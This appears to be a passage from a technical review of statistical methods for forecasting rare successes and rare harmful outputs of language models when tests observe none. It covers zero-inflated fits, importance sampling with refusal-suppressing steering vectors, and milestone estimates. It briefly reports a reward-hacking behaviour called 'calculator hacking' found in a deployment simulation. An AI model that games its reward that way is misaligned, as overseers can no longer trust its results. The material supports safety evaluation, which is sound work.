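Both fits predict that eight problems will be solved exactly once, because the zero-inflated beta has half as many solvable problems with zero successes but twice the α. The predicted numbers of problems solved twice and three times differ by only about one between the models, while each count typically varies by about two by chance. Even a model with 30 impossible problems and α = 0.8 is hard to exclude, though it fits somewhat worse. Its predicted counts for one, two and three successes are 8, 7.2 and 6.7, and its coverage never exceeds 0.70.

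More attempts at the 40 unsolved problems would separate the two fits better than more analysis of the existing counts. By attempt 10,000 on each problem, the plain beta predicts 24 newly solved problems, with chance variation of about 3, and the zero-inflated beta predicts 17, with chance variation of about 2. A result of 25 would therefore favor the plain beta and 16 the zero-inflated beta, but 20 or 21 would not clearly favor either. The experiment would take up to 396,000 attempts.

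### Harmful outputs at deployment scale

How much the treatment of zeros matters depends on how the evaluator will use the forecast. Suppose a "success" is a harmful output, a prompt produced none in 100 attempts, and users will send the prompt a million more times. A developer may want to know how many harmful outputs to expect or whether there will be any.

| Treatment | Expected harmful outputs in a million uses | Chance of none |
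|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform prior | 9,800 | 0.0001 |
| Jeffreys prior | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Beta, α = 0.2 | 1,980 | 0.16 |
| Beta, α = 0.1 | 990 | 0.40 |
| Zero-inflated beta | 1,920 | 0.51 |

All the treatments except the plug-in estimate give expected numbers of harmful outputs within a factor of ten of each other. The expected number comes mostly from the possibility that p is not far below 0.01, and 100 failures provide evidence about that. The chance of seeing no harmful output depends on how likely much smaller values of p are, and the failures provide almost no evidence about those values. A rough prior is therefore good enough for a developer deciding how many moderators to hire, but the shape of the prior's lower tail matters far more if a single harmful output would be a disaster.

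The plug-in estimate is the worst choice for either question, but it is still in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the observed failure rate by the expected number of queries. If a test finds no failures, this forecast is zero however many queries are expected.

Safer models have more requests with zero observed harmful answers, so their forecasts depend more on how zeros are treated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.2-1B gave at least one harmful answer to 99.5% of the requests, leaving almost no zeros. Olmo-3-7B gave at least one to only 17.9%. For the other 82%, a forecast at a million or a billion queries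 depends on an assumption about the tail, even after more than three million samples in total.

No treatment of zeros can correct for requests that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a rare kind of input that appears only in deployment biases a forecast toward too few failures. If behavior on common inputs says little about behavior on rare ones, a forecaster who sees only the common inputs cannot predict failures on the rare ones.

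### Capability forecasts and reinforcement learning

For capability forecasts, it helps to estimate what a fixed number of attempts would achieve, instead of how many attempts a fixed goal would require. For the 396,000 extra attempts, the plain beta implies about 16,000 attempts per newly solved problem, the zero-inflated beta 24,000 and the beta with α = 0.1 about 27,000. All three figures are below 30,000, so someone willing to run that many attempts per solution does not need to choose between the models. The choice does matter to someone who has promised 90% coverage, because that goal might require 100,000 attempts per problem or be unattainable.

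When the ability is dangerous, underestimating α is usually worse than overestimating it, because someone with a larger budget could still draw out the ability.

Reinforcement learning raises the same question over a much shorter range. A model trains on its own attempts at problems that a program can check, and in one common method, GRPO, it learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. As Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, explain, a group of G attempts is useful with probability

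1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For very hard problems, this is almost the same as the chance of at least one success. Kazdan and colleagues say one use for their forecasts is deciding how large such batches should be.

For a zero-success problem in the running example, the chance that the next eight attempts include a success is about 1.5% under both the plain and the zero-inflated beta. With 128 attempts, it is 15% under the plain beta and 14% under the zero-inflated beta. The uniform prior gives 7% for eight attempts and 56% for 128, so a training team that relied on it would greatly overestimate its chance of a success. The two fitted models differ substantially only when the team wants a group large enough to make a success likely. Under the plain beta, a 50% chance of a success takes about 3,100 more attempts. Under the zero-inflated beta, no group is large enough, because the problem has a 50%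 chance of being impossible. Long forecasts matter less in training, since each update changes the model and therefore p.

Dropping zero-success problems from training is riskier than misjudging α. Chakma and colleagues re-examined a rule that excludes prompts for which the model earned no reward during training. The rule removed 218 prompts, but in a later evaluation with 128 attempts per prompt, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

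### How far the published tests reach

The main tests of beta forecasts cover a small part of the range these budgets require. Feng and colleagues extrapolated tenfold in their main test of SABER, from 100 attempts to 1,000. Over a tenfold extrapolation, the two fits to the running example differ by only three percentage points, and SABER's mean error was 1.66 points, so an accurate forecast at that range is weak evidence for either fit. Estimating the 90% budget requires a thousandfold extrapolation under the plain beta and a millionfold extrapolation with α = 0.1.

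Kazdan and colleagues say they predict coverage on the scale of 10,000 attempts from dozens to hundreds of samples. They acknowledge that frontier laboratories need forecasts several orders of magnitude further out, and hope the lessons will transfer. They cannot check this against their "ground truth" data, because the data stop at 10,000 attempts per problem and also contain problems with no successes, including the 87 CodeContests problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved.

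Those zeros do no harm for targets up to 10,000 attempts, because the unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues needs no assumption about them. They become a problem when a researcher replaces each observed rate with an estimate of p. Singh and Singh compare two ways of doing so on the CodeContests data. Raw rates, with zeros left at zero, give an unsolved fraction of 0.713 at 1,000 attempts. Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a success and half a failure to each problem, gives 0.678. At 10,000 attempts, the smoothed rates would imply coverage of about 60%, but the model had solved only 38% of the problems in that many attempts. The treatment of zeros in the evaluation data can therefore change how accurate a forecasting method appears.

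Singh and Singh also separate errors caused by limited data from errors caused by the beta assumption. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, they calculated the range of unsolved fractions at 1,000 attempts consistent with the exact distribution of counts from a smaller budget. The range was 0.0009 to 0.168 with 16 attempts per problem, and 0.066 to 0.068 with 64. This fits the rough limit of b² from "What success counts cannot determine about large k", since 1,000 is above 16² (256) and below 64² (4,096).

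A beta distribution fitted to nearly the same 64-attempt counts forecast 0.087, about a third too high. The forecast was wrong because the left tail of the success rates on these MATH problems did not have the shape of a beta distribution. Sampling noise cannot explain the error, because the calculation assumed unlimited problems. The error made the coverage forecast too low, as most of SABER's errors did.

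Nobody has yet tested these methods on forecasts that extrapolate far enough for the treatments to disagree most. A test at a million attempts per problem would take 100 million attempts on a benchmark of 100 problems, or fewer if the researcher stopped attempting each problem after its first success. That may be practical for a small model on short problems, but hardly for an agent that works for hours on each attempt.

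### What evaluations report

Some recent evaluations avoid the difficulty by not extrapolating. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on Chinese chess, giving each model three trials at each of 119 positions. In one condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22.1% of the positions with one trial and 38.7% with three, so about 73 positions had no success in three trials. The paper sensibly states that three trials "do not support extrapolation to larger budgets".

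Even without extrapolation, error bars can omit the uncertainty about tasks with no successes. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) used 16 attempts at each of 89 computer-terminal tasks for its main results. To measure uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled each task's observed attempts with replacement. A task with 16 failures has 16 failures in every resample, so it adds nothing to the error bar. At k = 16, resampling can turn a solved task into an unsolved one but never the reverse. In the running example, the same procedure would give an average coverage of 0.56 at 100 attempts, and no resample could exceed the observed 0.60.

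An interval based on the sample standard error shrinks to a single point at zero if every observation is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns about this in simulations of model comparisons and adds that a sample standard error of zero does not prove that the true variance is zero. Some of the more conservative intervals it tests keep a positive width in this case.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) came closer to fully disclosing how they treated zeros. They regenerated answers to real conversations with a new model and used them to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release. They report using Jeffreys smoothing to keep ratios finite when a count is zero, but using the raw counts in their preregistered tests. They also preregistered the lowest rate at which they expected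 to detect a new kind of misbehavior, about 0.003%. A service with a billion conversations a day could have 30,000 cases daily at that rate, so a test that finds no new misbehavior doesn't rule out thousands of cases a day.

Such a disclosure lets readers spot when smoothing alone has created a difference between two rates. With no cases in 50,000 simulated conversations and none in 200,000 real ones, the smoothed rates differ by a factor of four purely because of the sample sizes. The largest error that Williams and colleagues found arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the production environment well enough, not because of smoothing. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, but the actual rate was 35.2.

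Chakma and colleagues set a good example of how to report attempt budgets. They estimated how many attempts per prompt two independent evaluations would need to agree on which prompts are hard. Agreement of 0.80 required about 40 attempts, 0.90 required 242 and 0.95 required 2,111. Because their data stopped at 128 attempts, they labeled the last two figures as projections and advised against acting on them without further measurement.

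Feng and colleagues are more confident and propose a robustness measure called Budget@τ, the predicted number of attempts needed to reach a success rate τ, which evaluators could report from small-budget data alone. The measure is easy to understand, but it shares the forecast's extreme sensitivity to α, and it has no finite value if τ is above the ceiling set by impossible requests. An appendix to their paper describes such a ceiling and gives a zero-inflated version of the forecast, so an evaluator could report Budget@τ with and without zero inflation.

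For targets beyond the budget, Singh and Singh recommend reporting the exact target and sampling design, along with a range that does not depend on a model of the tail. They also recommend presenting every model-based forecast as conditional on its assumptions and reporting its accuracy on held-out data. Their simplest range uses only the number of zeros. For new problems like those in the running example, it puts coverage at 10,000 attempts between 0.50 and 1.00 with 95% confidence. This range is too wide to guide a purchase, but it shows how much of a narrower forecast's precision comes from the assumed tail.

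In the running example, the model made 100 attempts at each of 100 problems, never solved 40 of them and solved eight exactly once. Coverage was 0.60 at 100 attempts and would probably be about 0.65 at 200. At 10,000 attempts, the forecast is 0.84 if the left tail follows a power law with α = 0.2, and 0.77 if half of the unsolved problems are impossible. Under the first assumption, 90% coverage would take about 100,000 attempts per problem, while under the second, no number of attempts would reach it. The counts are not evidence for one assumption over the other.

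## Measuring a small success probability without seeing a success

One hundred failures in a row are almost equally likely whether p is one in ten thousand or one in a billion. To tell these apart without making many more attempts, an evaluator needs other information, such as the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, the results of a modified copy of the model, progress on parts of the problem, or results from other models. Each of these can give an estimate far below 1/b, where b is the number of attempts, but the estimate can be wrong by several powers of ten.

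### The probability of a known correct answer

If the evaluator already has a correct answer, a single pass through the model gives the probability of each of its tokens, given the ones before it. Their product is the chance that the model writes exactly that answer. Writing it is one way to succeed, so

p ≥ P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

The probabilities must come from the same set-up as the attempts, including the prompt and the temperature. If the attempts use nucleus sampling that would remove even one token of the reference answer, the bound is zero.

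The bound may be close to p for a one-word answer, but it is usually far too low for a long answer because it counts only one of a huge number of possible wordings. If a model always writes a correct 200-token proof but varies the wording, it might give each token of the reference proof a probability of 0.9. The bound would then be 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^(−10), although p is 1. This proves that p is above 0 but is useless for forecasting success at 10,000 attempts.

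A model that reasons before it answers has the same difficulty even when the final answer is short, because many chains of reasoning can lead to that answer. The evaluator can reuse the 100 failed attempts by averaging the probability that the model assigns to the correct final answer at the end of each chain. This average is an unbiased estimate of p and is rarely exactly zero. But by the end of a long chain, the model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. If p comes mostly from rare chains that reach the correct answer, and none of the 100 sampled chains did, the estimate will be much too low.

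### Extrapolating to new queries

Jones and colleagues used the probability of a fixed answer to study rare harmful outputs. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit a particular piece of information. The researchers then computed the probability that the model under test would reply with one fixed sentence containing that information. They note that this measure misses other correct replies. For chlorine gas, the fixed sentence names two ingredients, and a sentence that names them in the opposite order is just as informative.

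They wanted to forecast the largest p among n new queries from a smaller sample of m queries. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute p for each of the m queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability.

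The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values approximately follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on these axes. The alternative tested was to fit a normal distribution to all m scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal.

The samples had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the forecasts were for up to 1,000 times as many. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

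| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest p among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output, with one output per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough, though clearly better than the log-normal ones. The Gumbel forecast of the largest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The log-normal fit did worse partly because typical queries determined its tail.

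In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues used sampling instead of a fixed sentence, drawing 100 outputs per query and counting those that contained a keyword. The average error in the largest p fell to 0.17 powers of ten. However, the largest probabilities were mostly above 0.1, where a forecast has little room to be wrong by a large factor. Queries with no successes did not affect the forecast, because the method uses only the ten largest probabilities. When fewer than ten queries had any success, the researchers raised the number of outputs per query to 500.

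These forecasts extrapolate to more queries, not to more attempts at one query. In the running example, the equivalent would be forecasting how easy the easiest of 10,000 new problems is. That depends on the problems with the highest success probabilities, whereas coverage at large k depends on those with the lowest. The method therefore suits cases where an attacker can try thousands of different prompts for the same harmful output, but it gives no forecast for the 40 zero-success problems.

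### Sampling from a changed model

Importance sampling draws attempts from a modified model that succeeds more often, called the proposal, and then corrects for the modification. For each attempt x, the evaluator computes its probability P(x) under the original model and Q(x) under the proposal. The estimate from n attempts is

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the successful attempts

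A success that the proposal made 1,000 times more likely counts as one thousandth of a success. This correction lets us use the proposal's successes to estimate the original model's success rate. Researchers did not apply it when they changed a model's activations to solve problems it had missed.

Suppose the original model solves a problem with probability 0.0001, the proposal solves it with probability 0.2, and every correct answer is 2,000 times more likely under the proposal. In 100 attempts, the proposal succeeds about 20 times. Each success has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 20 × 0.0005 / 100 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 20%. Plain sampling would need 250,000 attempts for the same precision.

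Now suppose there is a second way to solve the problem. The original model finds it with probability 0.0009, so the true p is 0.001, but the proposal finds it with probability only 0.0001. In 99% of experiments with 100 attempts, the proposal never uses the second method. The estimate is then about 0.0001, which is ten times too low, and the error can't be seen in the results. In the remaining 1%, one such solution appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to about 0.09, which is 90 times too high. Nearly every individual estimate is therefore badly wrong, even though the estimator is unbiased.

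Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula:

variance of the estimate = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the proposal's success probability. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the proposal's mix of successful answers differs from the original model's mix. With only the first method, D is 0. With both, D is about 1,600, and the standard error is nine times p. Plain sampling with 100 attempts has a standard error of about three times p, so the proposal makes the estimate worse even though it succeeds 200 times as often.

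Q is harder to match to P when answers are long, because the weight P(x)/Q(x) is a product over all the tokens. If each token's log ratio varies independently by about 0.1, the weight of a 10,000-token answer typically varies by a factor of e^10, or about 20,000.

### Tests of importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed an early version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, whose output was fully determined by the input. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. They measured these probabilities with about 4 billion random inputs and picked tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

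Importance sampling generally did best. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated into its tail did less well, but they also beat plain sampling. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities. An evaluator with a new problem would not have those probabilities and so could not make the same adjustment.

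Angell and colleagues studied the setting that matters for repeated attempts, where the prompt is fixed and the outputs are random. They built the proposal by adding a vector to the model's activations that made refusals less likely. They then brought it closer to the original model by mixing the steered and original models' token probabilities, and by switching back to the original model partway through the answer. They searched over these settings on a tenth of the queries and used the resulting proposal for all of them. On harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. Across their tests, the method reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20.

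That comparison leaves out every request with no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples, which was 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. The test therefore supports importance sampling where successes are rare but observable, and gives little evidence about requests with no observed successes. For one such request, importance sampling gave an estimated probability of 5 × 10^(−12) that Phi-4 would answer harmfully. That estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the proposal distribution missed the most likely kind of harmful answer.

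Yang and colleagues tested much smaller probabilities, down to 10^(−9), on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Their proposal is a copy of the model trained to raise a substitute score that is easier to optimize than the event itself, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7), the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within about 1.2 powers of ten of the truth.

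Whether a token appears is easier to score than whether a proof is correct. A substitute score that favours one kind of solution can steer the proposal away from the others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators cannot detect a kind of success from the observed weights if the proposal has not produced it. For example, if an evaluator builds a proposal for a mathematics problem by adding a hint to the prompt, most of the solutions will follow the hint. If the original model would usually solve the problem another way, the estimate will probably be too low.

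*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which edits a complete answer step by step, accepting or rejecting each edit to move towards unusual outputs. Yang and colleagues found that this method never produced any of their events with probabilities below about 10^(−5). Small edits may not lead from an ordinary answer to a very different one.

### Splitting a task into milestones

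A long task may have intermediate steps that the model passes much more often than it finishes the task. If every successful attempt must pass milestones 1 to m in order, then

p = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone m, given m − 1)

The evaluator starts the model at each milestone in turn, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the rates. If the model passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, p, its probability of completing the whole task, is 0.0001. One hundred attempts at each milestone would give about ten successes per milestone and an estimate of p with a relative standard error of around 60%. Four hundred attempts at the whole task would probably produce no successes.

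Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this method in 2024 for evaluating dangerous capabilities. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested it on ten tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, making 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each milestone. When success required passing every milestone in order, the measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer had to be correct, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low because the models found ways to finish that skipped the prescribed steps.

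Højmark and colleagues also tested Phuong and colleagues' second method, expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates several continuations, and an expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first that looks useful. Picking the i-th continuation multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), as a penalty for the expert's help.

| Task | Measured success rate | Milestones | Expert best-of-N |
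|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a program | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Calculate freon volumes | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Double a number repeatedly | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.004 |

The expert method's estimates were far too low on every task. It at least halves the estimate at each step, even when the model needs no help. Doubling a number takes eight easy steps, and (1/2)^8 is about 0.004, the estimate in the table.

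The milestone method usually underestimated the success rate by less than half. Its worst error, a factor of 30, came on the only task with a success rate below 0.2. That rate was based on three successes, so the exact factor is uncertain, but this is the only task that resembles those where an evaluator would need the method, because success is rare.

If the model never passes one of the milestones, the zero-numerator problem returns for that milestone. Even so, failures at several milestones can put a tighter limit on p than failures at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four milestones and ten failures at each. Ten failures alone are consistent with a rate of up to 0.31 at 97.5% confidence. But the four rates cannot all be that high, because 40 failures would then be very unlikely. Together, the failures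 limit the product of the four rates to about 0.00006, whereas 40 failures at the whole task would limit p only to about 0.09.

The chance of success over repeated attempts depends on how much progress the model keeps after a failure. If each failure sends the model back to the start, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the 40 failures to show that the chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 tries, counting each attempt at a single milestone as one try. If the model keeps every milestone it has passed, the same failures support that bound for only ten tries. Independent attempts, as in pass@k, match the first case. An attacker who can save partial progress has a much better chance of finishing. Both results assume that the model is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the evaluator's prepared starting point, and the test does not check this.

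Højmark and colleagues suggested using weighted ensemble sampling to avoid fixed milestones. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since tried it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their procedure pauses many attempts partway through, groups them by how promising they look, and then copies attempts in groups with few members and discards some from crowded groups. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight. The unmodified model generates all the text, and the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups.

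The method's efficiency depends on the grouping. In a test with a small story-writing model and a toxic output that had a probability of about 0.00001, the best version was as precise as plain sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. The figure was 0.38 when grouping by the toxicity of the text so far and 0.18 when grouping at random, so both did worse than plain sampling. Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability. A score that identifies promising partial answers is probably harder to find for a proof than for a toxic story.

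A related method raises a threshold in stages and multiplies the chances of passing each one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply it to the internal activations in Wu and Hilton's problem, where importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their method was less biased than the best earlier one, but the earlier method could score better when the scoring rule penalized underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

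### Predicting p from other models and features

The other approach keeps the success counts but gives each problem its own prior, based on covariates that predict difficulty, such as another model's results. A common prior fitted to all the counts gives each of the 40 zero-success problems in the running example the same 60% chance of being solved by attempt 10,000. If another model has also attempted these problems, its results can help separate the hard ones from the very hard ones.

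UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that evaluators often run several models on the same tasks but overlook this structure in their statistics. A simple model that uses it works on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of p for this model = a + c × (log-odds of p for the other model) + a random term

The evaluator estimates a, c and the spread of the random term from all 100 problems, using the exact likelihood for the zeros. The equation then gives each problem a prior, which the evaluator updates using that problem's 100 failures.

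Suppose c is 1, a is −4 and the random term has a standard deviation of 2. If the other model solves one zero-success problem in 20% of attempts, the prior median for p is about 0.005. After 100 failures, the chance of at least one success by attempt 10,000 is about 95%. If the other model solves a second problem in only 0.1% of attempts, the same chance is about 30%. The average of these forecasts over many problems may be the same as the common prior's 60%, but they show the evaluator which problems further attempts are most likely to solve.

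The equation's fit depends mostly on problems that at least one of the models solves fairly often. For the hardest problems, the evaluator extrapolates the equation to values of p that can't be checked against either model's counts. If both models have failed every attempt at a problem, the other model's results add little information. The relationship may also not hold for individual problems, for example when one model saw the solution during training.

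There is evidence that visible features can leave p very uncertain. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. Rewording alone could change the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. The most extreme examples are the highest of 25 estimates, so chance and estimation error probably exaggerate them. Even so, if two requests with nearly the same meaning can differ this much, a prior based on topic or length should be wide.

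### When to make more attempts instead

The choice of method depends first on what the evaluator has access to.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a known answer | Token probabilities | A reference solution |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities, and usually the weights | A proposal that finds every likely kind of success |
| Milestones | Ordinary sampling | Ordered steps that every success must pass |
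| Weighted ensemble | Control over partly written answers, and usually activations | A good signal of progress |
| Problem-specific prior | Ordinary sampling | Other models' results or informative features |

An outside evaluator who can use a model only through a commercial interface often has no access to its token probabilities or weights, and so can't use the first two methods. An open problem has no reference solution, and perhaps nobody knows which steps a proof must include.

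An alternative to these special methods is to run more attempts on the zero-success problems. In the running example, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts on each of the 40 problems takes at most 36,000 more attempts. The plain beta predicts about 15 newly solved problems and the zero-inflated beta about 12. Each success provides an answer that someone can read and check, and the new counts improve the forecast for the remaining problems. Running more attempts is usually better if they take little time and compute and the target is only ten or a hundred times the budget. The special methods are more useful when each attempt takes hours, or when the target is so large that no feasible number of attempts comes close, as when forecasting whether a harmful output will occur in a billion uses.

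Even then, plain attempts can partly check the estimate. If importance sampling gives p = 0.001 for a problem with no observed successes, 3,000 further attempts should have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. An estimate of 10^(−12) is harder to test because we would expect all 3,000 attempts to fail, but a single genuine success among them would be strong evidence that the estimate was far too low.
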